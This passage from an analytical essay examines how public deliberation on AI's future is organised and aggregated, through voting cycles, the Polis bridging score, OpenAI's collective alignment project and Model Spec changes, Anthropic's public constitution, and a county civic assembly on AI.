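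Organisers who include people from other countries have to decide how much weight to give their views. Americans would have about 4% of the say over American companies' AI if everyone in the world counted equally, while everyone else would have none if only American voters counted. Organisers can't settle this with statistics, but they can publish the weights they used and show how the result changes with different ones.

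People who want no advanced AI at all are easier to reach, but organisers often don't give them the option of rejecting it. None of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues examined let participants rule out AI. This is partly because the study drew on papers about designing AI, and a project that participants had stopped would be unlikely to produce one. But the people they interviewed also said that participants could often discuss only how to use AI, not whether to use it.

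The wording of the invitation affects who takes part. "Help shape AI in our schools" will put off a parent who wants no AI in schools, while "What should our schools be like in 2040?" might not. The organisers should also put "no AI tutors" on the list of options from the start. Letting each family opt out is a partial answer, since a pupil can refuse the AI tutor only if the school still employs someone to teach them.

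### When every future loses to another

Even if everyone takes part, they may have no overall favourite. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three of the futures described earlier: Tool AI, in which systems have little freedom to act; Plan A, in which the United States and China slow down together; and d/acc, in which power is spread among communities.

| Group | Main concern | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
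|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI that acts on its own | Tool AI | Plan A | d/acc |
| 2 | Missing out on AI's benefits | Plan A | d/acc | Tool AI |
| 3 | Concentrated power | d/acc | Tool AI | Plan A |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer Tool AI to Plan A, groups 1 and 2 prefer Plan A to d/acc, and groups 2 and 3 prefer d/acc to Tool AI. Each future therefore loses to another by two to one, even though each group's ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

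A chair who holds two votes in a row, eliminating the loser of the first, can choose the winner, because whichever future is left out of the first vote wins the second. If the first vote is between Tool AI and Plan A, for example, Tool AI wins and then loses to d/acc. The chair could then truthfully report that participants preferred d/acc to Tool AI by two to one, without mentioning that they preferred Plan A to d/acc by the same margin.

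Organisers who ask only for first choices would see a three-way tie and miss the cycle. They could have people score each future from 0 to 10 and add up the scores, which can't produce a cycle. But one person's 8 may mean the same as another's 6, and people who expect a close result have a reason to exaggerate their scores.

### The Polis measure

In Polis, participants agree, disagree or pass on one short statement at a time, and can add statements of their own. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* how the software looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. It fills in each missing vote with the average vote on that statement and excludes anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements. It then places participants on a two-dimensional map, where people who vote alike are close together, and sorts them into two to five opinion groups.

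For each group, the software estimates how likely a member is to agree with a statement:

estimated agreement = (agree votes + 1) ÷ (all votes + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 stop a group with very few votes from getting an extreme estimate, and they give a group with no votes an estimate of one half. The software then multiplies all the groups' estimates together. *Group Informed Consensus*, published by the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that runs Polis, says the aim is to counter the "tyranny of the majority".

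Suppose 116 people discuss AI tutors, fall into groups of 98 and 18, and all vote on two statements:

| Statement | Agree in the group of 98 | Agree in the group of 18 | Total supporters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Schools should use AI tutors in every subject" | 89 | 3 | 92 | 90/100 × 4/20 = 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| "Schools may use AI tutors if pupils can ask for a teacher instead" | 59 | 11 | 70 | 60/100 × 12/20 = 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |

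The second statement scores twice as high, despite having 22 fewer supporters. Even if all 98 people in the large group backed the first statement, its score would rise only to about 0.2. This gives the 18 nearly a veto, which seems fair if they are the parents of deaf pupils and less fair if they work for a rival tutoring company.

The result depends heavily on how the software draws the groups. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, point out that the score ignores group size. With 60 supporters among 100 people, split into groups of 70 and 30, the score is 0.36 if 60% of each group agrees, leaving aside the small correction for low numbers. It rises to about 0.43 if everyone in the smaller group agrees but only a minority of the larger group, 30 of 70, does. Remesh, another platform, uses the lowest level of agreement in any group, so it would score the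 even split higher.

Blair and colleagues also tested a version of the Polis measure on data from the time of the 2007 French presidential election, when 2,836 voters marked every candidate they approved of, separately from the official ballot. Of these voters, 47%, from across the political range, approved of the centrist François Bayrou, but the measure ranked him 11th out of 12 because of how the method happened to group the voters. The ranking also became noticeably less reliable when more than half of the votes were missing. In the typical Polis dataset they cite, about 85% are missing, because people see only some of the statements.

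The proposed method replaces the single grouping with many. To assess a statement, it takes each of the other statements in the discussion and splits people into those who approve of that other statement and those who don't. It then measures support for the assessed statement on each side and averages the results. On the French data, this method handled missing votes much better.

The organisers also influence the result. According to Gelauff, they write the opening statements, decide which new ones to accept and choose whom to tell about the discussion. The software builds each new grouping on the last one, so the published groups can't be reproduced from the votes alone. Gelauff therefore recommends that organisers analyse the votes again afterwards. A ministry should also be careful about announcing that the public has "two camps", since the software can't report fewer than two.

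Organisers can instead choose a set of statements that reflects the range of opinion. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares this approach with the search for cross-group agreement. If the ministry published ten statements in proportion to opinion, the group of 18 would get one or two of them but could not veto the others. Gelauff cites some evidence that people like this kind of method. In a randomised trial from 2024, participants felt better represented by a summary based on voting theory than by the Polis summary.

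### Agreement on vague statements

Loose wording made agreement easy in the workshop on openness in AI, and it could raise a Polis score too. Both groups might support "schools should use AI responsibly" even if one takes it to mean AI tutors in every subject and the other takes it to mean hardly any. Their disagreement might not show until the ministry has to decide what to buy.

*Agora* (2026) describes a system for teaching people to find consensus. It scores support and quality separately, and gives "the wage should be fair" as an example of a statement that may have high support but low quality. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders*, warn that software that looks only for agreement may favour bland statements over ones concrete enough for a peace agreement.

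Vagueness may be less effective at winning support than this suggests. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) expected vaguer statements to win broader support, but found no such relationship in two large public discussions. Vagueness seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents.

The researchers measured vagueness by asking raters whether a statement permits or prohibits various concrete cases. If a share *x* of the raters thinks the statement permits a case, the disagreement is 4*x*(1 − *x*), which is 0 when all agree and 1 when they split evenly. The statement's score is its average disagreement over all the cases. One weakness is that language models stood in for the raters in the public discussions. Another is that the researchers compared different statements, not vague and precise versions of the same one.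 The benefits planners could compare two such versions by showing half the claimants a promise of an answer "quickly" and the other half a promise of one "within ten days".

### From a wish to a requirement

The same test can help turn a wish into something an inspector can check. One wish for 2040 was that every child should still have a teacher who knows them well.

The ministry could start by asking the people who made the wish to describe a case where it would have failed. A father might say that his daughter ate lunch alone for a month after her best friend moved away, and nobody noticed because the AI tutor kept her marks up. He wants someone at school to notice when a child is unhappy, which is more specific than "knows them well".

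Officials could then draft a requirement that every pupil have a named teacher, who is responsible for at most 30 pupils and talks to each of them alone for 20 minutes every two weeks. A teacher with 30 pupils would spend five hours a week on this. The imaginary country with a million pupils and 40,000 teachers would need about 33,300 of those teachers to take part, so the rule is only just feasible.

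Next, they would try the draft on difficult cases, such as a video call, a teacher who spends the 20 minutes reading out the AI tutor's report, or a pupil who refuses to come. A group of ten parents, teachers and pupils could judge each case. If five think a video call counts and five don't, the disagreement score is 1, and the officials need to add a sentence about video calls. If nine of the ten agree, the score is 0.36, and the officials may leave the wording alone.

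A clear requirement can be met without achieving its purpose. *Measuring social consensus* (2024) gives the example of air temperature, which a building manager can set exactly without making anyone comfortable. Similarly, a school could hold every meeting on time while its teachers learn nothing about their pupils. Inspectors should therefore also ask a random sample of pupils each year whether any teacher would notice if something were wrong.

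Finally, the people who made the wish should vote on the requirement after seeing its cost. If 95% supported the wish but only 65% support the requirement, the other 30% liked the idea but not its price or details, and the ministry should find this out before it drafts a law. Konya and colleagues recommend a similar final vote whenever a language model has written a statement on a group's behalf.

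### Minority reports

The ministry also needs to know why 35% of participants didn't support the requirement. Those participants could write a short minority report explaining what they object to, why, and what would change their minds.

Some pupils may not want any teacher to know them well, perhaps because they are hiding something from their parents. Some teachers may think five hours a week is too much to take from lessons. The ministry could easily satisfy the pupils by letting them choose another adult or decline the meetings, but it couldn't have learned this from the 65% figure.

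Companies have the same problem when they write rules for AI from public votes. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that this involves a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants choose govern the system. A minority report lets the company see whom a rule would hurt, though it doesn't give the losing side power.

Minority reports also give organisers less reason to be vague, because not everyone has to agree on the same wording. The reports can contain predictions, which others can check later. For example, if the teachers who object expect the 20-minute talks to turn into form-filling, inspectors can check a few years later whether that happened.

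### One shared vision or several

The best argument for a single vision is that some decisions allow only one answer. Two countries signing a treaty on AI chips, for example, have to agree on one text. A single agreed goal also prevents officials from picking the version that suits them, and lets auditors judge whether they reached it.

But full agreement may be the wrong goal. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) describes how early theorists of deliberation treated consensus as its ultimate aim, a view critics have largely discredited because people's values, interests and readings of the facts differ too much. If the participants' preferences form a cycle, a single vision may just be the one the chair favoured. Compromise can also remove the most radical ideas, which may come from the people worst served by present arrangements. Those people may need their own workshop before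 they join a mixed one.

How people's visions should be combined depends largely on whether different places can make different choices. One town can use AI tutors in every subject and another in none, and each can learn from the other's mistakes. But a town that bans a dangerous AI system isn't safe if the next town runs it, so the towns need a common rule.

People can accept a common rule without sharing a vision. For example, supporters of Tool AI, Plan A and d/acc might all want developers to report serious accidents. Tool AI supporters might want this because accidents show when AI has too much freedom, Plan A supporters because inspectors need the information, and d/acc supporters because communities can't defend themselves against dangers they haven't heard of. Organisers could publish the three visions separately, along with a list of requirements that all three groups accept.

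That list would probably be short and modest, like the ministry's policy that worked in all four scenarios. It would leave out who owns the most powerful AI and who can switch it off, because the three groups want different things. Whoever decides those questions will have to overrule some participants and should explain to them why.

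## How the results reach AI companies

When an AI company asks the public about its products, it chooses the questions, interprets the answers and decides what to change. People it overrules can't vote it out, whereas parents overruled by a ministry may vote against the government at the next election.

The company behind the AI maths tutor could ask outsiders about at least five kinds of decision:

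| Decision | A question about the tutor | How far AI companies have opened it |
|---|---|---|
| What to research | Should we work on noticing when a pupil is unhappy? | They collect people's wishes, but staff set the agenda |
| How the model behaves | Should a pupil get a hint before the answer? | Several have asked about 1,000 people or more, and some rules have changed |
| Who may use it | May a ten-year-old use it without an adult? | OpenAI asked about erotica for adults, then decided by itself |
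| When to release it | How often may it be wrong before schools get it? | Staff decide, sometimes with advice from outside testers |
| How fast to proceed | Should we wait a year before building a stronger one? | Executives and employees have made proposals |

Companies have opened decisions about behaviour furthest, probably because a sentence about behaviour costs little to change and is easy to change back.

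### Experiments from 2023 to early 2025

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. It said at the start that the experiments would not bind the company. In January 2024, it set up a team to turn the ideas into a working process. A speech in the archive of PDIS, a digital innovation unit in Taiwan's government, describes another early experiment with OpenAI, in which a survey of 1,000 Americans helped set the agenda for an online forum.

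Anthropic went further in 2023 and trained a model on rules the public chose. In Collective Constitutional AI, a project with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 Americans used Polis to vote on rules for a chatbot and add their own. Anthropic turned the rules that had support across opinion groups into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of its content overlapped with the constitution Anthropic had already written. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in tests than the one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well at language and maths.

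That model was a research experiment, and the project had a much smaller effect on Anthropic's product. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle from the project on respecting disability rights. This is only one principle, but anyone can trace it from a public vote to a model that people used, which isn't possible for the results of most workshops described so far.

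In 2023, Meta and Stanford University held a community forum on generative AI with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants discussed chatbots in small groups, questioned experts, and answered the same survey before and after. This method shows how people's opinions change once they know more. The published results are about opinions, so it is harder to tell whether the forum changed any of Meta's products.

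Meta also hosts a dataset of 233,319 comparisons recording which AI answers people in five countries preferred. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which describes the dataset, points out that AI models tend to produce similar answers, so people with different values may have no meaningful choice between them. The researchers therefore deliberately generated sets of answers that differed.

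OpenAI ran pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules and the behaviour of its models. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) says the pilots "directly informed some modifications" to its model specification, the Model Spec, but doesn't say which ones. It also acknowledges that the pilots did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

### The collective alignment project

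OpenAI's *Collective alignment*, published in August 2025, reports a fuller attempt. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could write in their own language. Each person reviewed five to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking.

One of the prompts was "would universal basic income help the us economy?" OpenAI had used AI to write answers that reflected different opinions, so a participant might have had to choose between an answer that took a side and one that listed arguments for and against. Participants also rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 to +10, and could add their own. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the criteria for this prompt. People wanted evidence from real trials of basic income and didn't want the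 answer to hint that poorer people are lazy.

OpenAI based the prompts on 12 principles from the Model Spec that seemed open to debate, such as fairness, expressing uncertainty, erotica and political manipulation. Participants did not read the Model Spec, and the 12 principles did not include the rule that OpenAI's instructions outrank those of developers and users, so participants had little chance to object to that rule.

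Next, OpenAI gave the Model Spec to one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same four answers according to that document. Participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, a random ranking would have matched theirs about half the time.

The 80% agreement may overstate how well the Model Spec matches people's preferences. OpenAI acknowledges that it had previously trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, which probably affected how the model interpreted the rules. A model that ignored the document and picked what people usually like could also have scored well. OpenAI could check this by having the same model rank the answers without the Model Spec, and again with some of its rules reversed. If agreement hardly changed, the 80% would be weak evidence about the document.

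Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. The largest gaps were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned these gaps into proposals in two ways.

In the automated version, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording, and tested it with the ranker. It kept the wording that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. This is fast, but a proposal can succeed because it suits that particular ranker, and OpenAI notes that a different underlying model might give different results.

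In the human-led version, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes. A model then classified participants' written reasons as supporting, contradicting or not addressing each proposal. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the AI to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated version missed. But a researcher couldn't read every response if OpenAI later asked a million people.

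Finally, OpenAI's staff reviewed the proposals. They considered safety policy, product changes already under way, whether a model could reliably work out a user's intent, and dangers that participants had no reason to think about. They adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. OpenAI distinguished clarifications, which fit the existing principles, from changes of principle, and warned that it was less likely to adopt changes to higher-level rules.

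### What happened to the proposals

Two summaries of the project, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), describe the same adopted change and the same two proposals that OpenAI did not adopt:

| Proposal | OpenAI's decision | In the Model Spec of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that the AI may write persuasive political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, politician or party | Adopted | Included |
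| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted, because of the risk of mass individual targeting | Still forbidden |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred for research and product work | Still restricted |

The earlier wording already allowed general persuasive content, so the adopted change is modest. It mostly makes it harder for a model to help one party's supporters and refuse another's. The version OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October allows the AI to write a speech for a candidate but requires it to refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor.

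This section of the Model Spec has the highest level of authority, which no developer or user can override. So participants could get a clarification at that level, but not the change of principle that many of them wanted.

OpenAI had a good reason to refuse. Someone ranking answers for a person writing to a neighbour wouldn't be prompted to think of a campaign sending ten million such letters, each tailored to its reader's fears. But participants might have changed their minds if OpenAI had explained this risk and asked again. OpenAI would then have known whether the public disagreed with its policy or hadn't considered the danger.

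In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI credits the public input project with several improvements in the update of 12 September 2025, about two weeks after the announcement. The notes on three later updates, the last in August 2026, don't mention the project. OpenAI may have continued to use the findings without crediting them, but outsiders can't tell.

The October 2025 version also adds material on mental health. In one example, a user who has lost his job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. This resembles what the researcher had inferred about indirect suicidal intent, but OpenAI presents the new material as part of a wider effort on users' well-being. OpenAI might have added the example without consulting anyone, so the resemblance doesn't show that participants prompted the addition.

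A change to a document affects users only if it also changes how the model behaves. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models from six companies, found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the company's Model Spec 79% of the time on average, and did worse on avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI reports that its newer models follow the Model Spec better. But to find out whether the September update changed the responses users get, someone would have to give the participants' prompts to models from before and after it.

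The participants never saw the final proposals. OpenAI lists this among the project's limitations and accepts that it may have misread their views. According to Hitzig and colleagues, 685 of the original participants came back for a follow-up study, in which OpenAI had them rank new answers to the old prompts. OpenAI could have taken a few more minutes to show them the new rule on political content and check whether it had understood them.

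### Who decided about erotica

The deferred proposal on erotica later became a product plan. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. After criticism, he replied that OpenAI was not the world's "moral police", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*.

Five months later, OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from staff, investors and advisors. OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment first, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

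Shelving the plan may well have been right. OpenAI had already noted that participants judged erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional dependence. But it shelved the plan after staff and investors objected, despite the participants' support, and there is no sign that it went back to the participants with the new concerns. It is also unclear whether their support led to the announcement, because many users and developers had been asking for a "grown-up mode" since 2024.

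### From participants' criteria to a score

In January 2026, Hitzig and colleagues at OpenAI also released the participants' criteria for 986 prompts as a dataset called CoVal. They used it to score how well AI models' answers matched what participants had asked for.

The fuller version contains about 15 criteria for each prompt, including ones that conflict. An answer earns points for each criterion it meets:

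points = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

Suppose 16 people gave an average rating of +6 to a criterion that OpenAI had supplied. The formula multiplies that average by the fourth root of 16, which is 2, so the criterion is worth 12 points. If a participant wrote their own criterion and rated it +10, it is worth only 10, because nobody else saw it. The formula therefore favours OpenAI's suggestions over those of participants. It makes sense to give more weight to a view that more people share, but participants could not support one another's ideas, as people can in Polis.

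A shorter version keeps up to four criteria that people rated highly and that don't conflict. For a prompt about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted the answer to include Islamic context, while others wanted it to leave out religious commentary. The shorter version includes neither request. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version tends to reflect the dominant views among participants.

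Some conflicts remained. One prompt came from a parent who wanted to talk to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. Under its short list of criteria, the AI should avoid expressing personal opinions but also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many religious parents would consider that affirmation an opinion. Both of the answers compared got full marks on both criteria.

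To test the scores, the researchers asked 982 people, including 297 newcomers, to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individual participants preferred the higher-scoring answer slightly more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the group's average ranking in about 75% of pairs, probably because averaging removes many individual differences. The scores are therefore a reasonable guide to what these participants liked overall, but only a weak one for any individual.

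Hitzig and colleagues found that the GPT-5 models they tested scored well above 50%. They offer the scores as a diagnostic tool and warn that a higher score isn't always better. They don't report that OpenAI changed a model in response to the scores.

### How a workshop could use the same route

Most of the exercises in earlier sections had no connection to a company, but their organisers can still send proposals to one. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists public feedback as one of four regular sources of changes to the Spec. The others are problems found inside the company, changes in its policies, and new products or capabilities. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and a broad group from different departments approves the final text.

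Participants who read the letter from 2036 might agree that an AI assistant must ask before it accepts a cut to the user's benefits. Since September 2025, the Model Spec has required agents to act only within limits that the user has agreed to, explicitly or implicitly. This rule doesn't settle whether the assistant must ask, because a claimant who tells it to "deal with the benefits agency" has arguably agreed to whatever it does.

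The organisers could therefore propose an example to go with the existing rule. OpenAI's own examples usually consist of a difficult request, one acceptable answer and one unacceptable answer. In this example, the acceptable answer would be to draft an appeal and send a question to the claimant's phone in the morning, and the unacceptable answer would be to accept the cut. OpenAI's staff could use a page like this much more easily than a report on dignity in 2036.

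The method works only for near-term problems. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec for the present or up to three months ahead, so a wish about schools in 2040 has no obvious place in it. The organisers would have to find some part of the wish that a current model could follow or violate. They would leave out anything about ownership, wages or who controls the company, because these aren't model behaviour.

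### Tools inside development teams

Developers can also think about the future themselves, before they have anything to show the public. Lisa Nathan, Predrag Klasnja and Batya Friedman introduced value scenarios in 2007 because ordinary design scenarios tend to describe one satisfied user soon after launch. A value scenario also covers people who don't use the product, the effects of nearly everyone else using it, the effects over many years, and the values it supports or undermines.

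For the maths tutor, an ordinary scenario might describe a girl who finally understands fractions. A value scenario would continue until every school has used the tutor for ten years. By then, the girl's younger brother has never watched an adult get a sum wrong and fix it, and their school can't find a maths teacher for the pupils who dislike the tutor.

Friedman and colleagues at the University of Washington later made the Envisioning Cards, which prompt teams to consider similar questions about stakeholders, time, values and widespread use. A team can draw a card during an ordinary design meeting. The cards are inexpensive and quick to use, but developers still answer the questions, and they may guess wrongly what a pupil or teacher would mind.

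Newer tools use AI to suggest harms. Zijie Wang and colleagues built Farsight, which works alongside the software developers use to write instructions for a language model. It shows developers news reports of related AI failures and suggests possible uses, who might be affected and what could go wrong. In a 2024 study of 42 people who build AI prototypes, participants became better at spotting possible harms on their own after using Farsight.

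After someone notices a harm, someone has to record it, persuade a manager that it matters, change the product and keep the change when the deadline approaches. These later steps can fail, as they did when OpenAI launched the flattering version of GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts. The Farsight study measured which harms people noticed and what they thought of the tool, but did not follow products to release.

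A large company could test these tools properly by giving them to half of its teams, chosen at random, and spending a year tracking every harm that either half recorded. It would then count how many of those harms led to a change that was still in the product at the end of the year. If the teams with the tools recorded twice as many harms as the others but released much the same products, the company should review how it approves releases before it buys more of the tools.

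### Behaviour and pace

In the second half of 2026, people at AI companies made several proposals about how fast to develop AI. More than 1,100 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined a law that would let the government block risky training and would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability.

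None of these proposals appears to have come from a survey, forum or assembly. Anthropic's survey of Americans included slowing development as an option, but a company can't learn from the answers whether people want a delay of two months or ten years, or what they would give up for it.

Companies have practical reasons to ask people how AI should behave before asking how fast it should be developed. OpenAI can change a rule about political speeches by itself, and can reverse the change if it goes badly. If it delays its AI by a year and its rivals don't, it loses customers, and the world may get the same AI only slightly later. OpenAI can also show people two political speeches and ask which is better, but people can't try out a decade of slower AI development.

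These are good reasons to design the question carefully, but the public still has an interest in the answer. Someone with an incurable disease may want AI research to go faster, and someone whose job is at risk may want time to retrain. Neither has special knowledge of how to train a model, but each knows better than an executive what a delay would mean to them.

A company could ask a mini-public whether Amodei's waiting period should last 60 days, a year or until outside testers are satisfied. Participants would hear from safety researchers, patients and workers, then answer twice, once assuming that rival companies also wait and once assuming that they don't. If most people chose a long wait only if rivals also waited, the company would have a mandate to seek an agreement with them, but not to wait alone. Because most Americans don't trust AI companies to make such decisions, someone else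 should probably run the exercise. People outside the United States would also have a good claim to take part, perhaps through a global assembly.

### The charge of participation-washing

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss and colleagues warned that companies might use public involvement to make their products look more legitimate without giving up any control, which they called participation-washing. They distinguished three kinds of participation. In participation as work, people supply useful labour, such as labelling images, often without recognition. In participation as consultation, designers ask for people's views in short, one-off exercises. In participation as justice, designers and communities build long-term relationships in which the communities have real power.

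OpenAI mostly consulted the participants in its project, but they also did some work for the company. They gave OpenAI a tool for scoring its models, which it would have had even if it had rejected every proposal. OpenAI released the data, so other researchers can also benefit. Participants had no vote on the outcome and no continuing role. The Model Spec includes the principle that "Humanity should be in control" of how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped, but OpenAI's staff approve every change to the Model Spec.

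Sloane and colleagues also object to assuming that participation works the same way everywhere and can simply be scaled up. OpenAI hopes to scale up its process, but with more people it would rely more on the automated route, which missed the indirect sign of suicidal intent. A larger sample would make the percentages more reliable but could leave less time to understand what each person meant.

OpenAI's published account contains a reasonable defence. OpenAI calls the project an early experiment, names legitimacy as an unsolved problem, and warns that people may find an automated process hard to interpret. A company that only wanted good publicity could have reported only the 80%. OpenAI also has to be able to refuse a popular request that would harm people who weren't asked, as tailored political messages might. But OpenAI also chose the prompts, built the ranker, interpreted the disagreements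 and judged the proposals, so an outsider has to trust it at each stage.

To show that participants had influence, a company needs evidence of what it would have done without them. Before the next study begins, its staff could list the rules they expect to change over the following six months and give the list to an outside auditor. Changes already on the list would not count as the public's influence. In 2025, such a list might have included the rule about indirect suicidal intent but not the clarification about political parties.

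OpenAI lost nothing by clarifying its rule on political speeches, so the change is weak evidence that participants had power. Adopting a rule that made ChatGPT less engaging or delayed a product would be much stronger evidence if staff had opposed the rule beforehand.

A company that wants to share some power could start with the lowest level of its specification. In OpenAI's specification, this level consists of "guideline" rules, which cover things like tone and style. Users can override them, so a bad one would do limited harm. The company could promise to adopt any change at this level that two-thirds of participants support after seeing the final wording and the arguments against it. If it refused one, it would have to publish its reasons, so anyone could count the refusals.

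## How the results reach governments and international bodies

Governments can do things that no AI company can. A county council can decide what software its staff use, the EU can fine companies that break its rules, and two countries can agree to inspect each other's data centres. When public bodies ask people about AI, they mostly ask a mini-public to make recommendations rather than to describe a desirable future. They use scenarios and backcasting only in some cases, if at all.

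### Snohomish County's assembly

Snohomish County, in Washington State, has more than 870,000 residents. In July 2025, its council voted 3–1 to have an assembly of residents recommend how the county should use AI, according to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026). Civic Genius, a programme of the nonprofit National Civic League, ran the assembly with money from five foundations.

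The organisers posted 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more by hand to social services, so that people without a permanent address could take part. They chose 40 residents by lot from those who replied, balancing the group by age, gender, race and location, and offered each $500 for about 40 hours of work. Thirty-two came on the first day and 29 finished. These figures come from *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, an article written in partnership with Civic Marketplace, a company whose chief executive spoke to the assembly.

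KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) describes the three weekends. On the first, participants questioned experts and saw a list of the AI tools the county already used, including one that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. Some were annoyed that officials had chosen these tools without involving them. On the second weekend, they acted out imagined scenes. In one, a caller dealing with a heart attack couldn't get an AI operator to recognise how serious it was. The participants then wrote proposals and stuck them on the walls for others to comment on.

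These scenes were the closest the assembly came to using a futures method, and they could have influenced the proposals. Participants might have written a different rule after a scene in which every human operator was busy and the AI answered immediately.

On the last weekend, participants voted anonymously on more than 50 proposals, and 35 got the 80% support they needed. A proposal that the county should use AI to help employees, not to replace a whole department or type of job, got 79%. If all 29 participants voted, it had 23 supporters, one short of the 24 it needed. Eleven of the 40 people chosen had dropped out or never come, so the result could easily have been different. The final report also includes proposals that won between 50% and 80%, under the weaker label "broad support".

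Participants agreed unanimously on only one proposal, that the county should use AI only if it is the best solution, considering factors such as the scale of the problem and accountability. Few people would vote against this, but it would be hard to show that an official had broken it. A more useful proposal would require a county employee to check an algorithm's result by hand and offer an appeal when that result harms a resident. This is close to the benefits planners' goal for 2036, but without the deadlines. Participants also asked the county to tell people when they are dealing with AI, and to set up an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county staff.

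The county kept its employees out of the assembly to protect the assembly's independence, so participants couldn't question the people who would have to carry out their rules. Nate Nehring, one of the two councillors behind the project, would have liked the county's IT staff to attend. Some participants complained that facilitators cut short discussion of the environmental effects of data centres to stay on the county's own use of AI. A few wrote environmental proposals in their own time, and the facilitators agreed to add these as an appendix.

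The Snohomish County Council had agreed beforehand to receive and respond to the civic assembly's recommendations on AI, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. The Herald expected the council to say which proposals it would adopt, which it wouldn't, and why. Assembly members presented their report on 8 July 2026, and the council recognised their work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*).

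It is unclear whether the council has adopted anything since. Jared Mead, the other councillor behind the project, says in Sanford's *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies* (2026) that the council probably can't adopt every proposal, but that it would be disappointing to "file them away". *Assembling in the Age of AI*, the think tank New America's advertisement for a November discussion of the assembly, describes the recommendations but no decision on them.

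The council can act quickly when it wants to. *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium* (Richmond, 2026) reports that in June the council approved an emergency pause on data centre development for at least six months. There is no sign that this resulted from the assembly, whose facilitators had tried to keep data centres off the agenda.

Backcasting would have tested whether the proposals could last. The rule on checking harmful results by hand could run into the same problem as the benefits plan if residents' AI assistants start disputing every parking fine. Working backwards from 2032, participants would have had to choose which decisions most need a person and when to hire the staff.

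### A panel of 150 Europeans

On 22 November 2026, about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU countries finished three months of work on how to strengthen democracy. They gave 23 recommendations to Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission. AI was one of the main topics, along with social media, political transparency and Europe's dependence on foreign technology. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience* contains no promise to adopt any of the recommendations or to reply by a certain date.

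Two weeks is too short to judge what will happen. Even if Virkkunen likes a recommendation, the Commission can only propose a law, which the European Parliament and national governments then have to pass. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of choosing decision-makers by lottery, counts ten completed European panels with around 2,000 members in all, and takes them as proof that citizens can deliberate across borders. The panels are probably good evidence of that, but a panel can deliberate well and still have no effect on the law.

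The Joint Research Centre's four scenarios for EU democracy cover much the same subject, so a panel could use them to test its ideas. For example, members who wanted more direct votes on policy might add limits after reading the scenario in which overloaded citizens let software vote for them.

### Risk assessments that the law already requires

EU law requires some companies to assess their own effects on society, under the European Commission's supervision. The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, children or fundamental rights. The AI Act puts a similar duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

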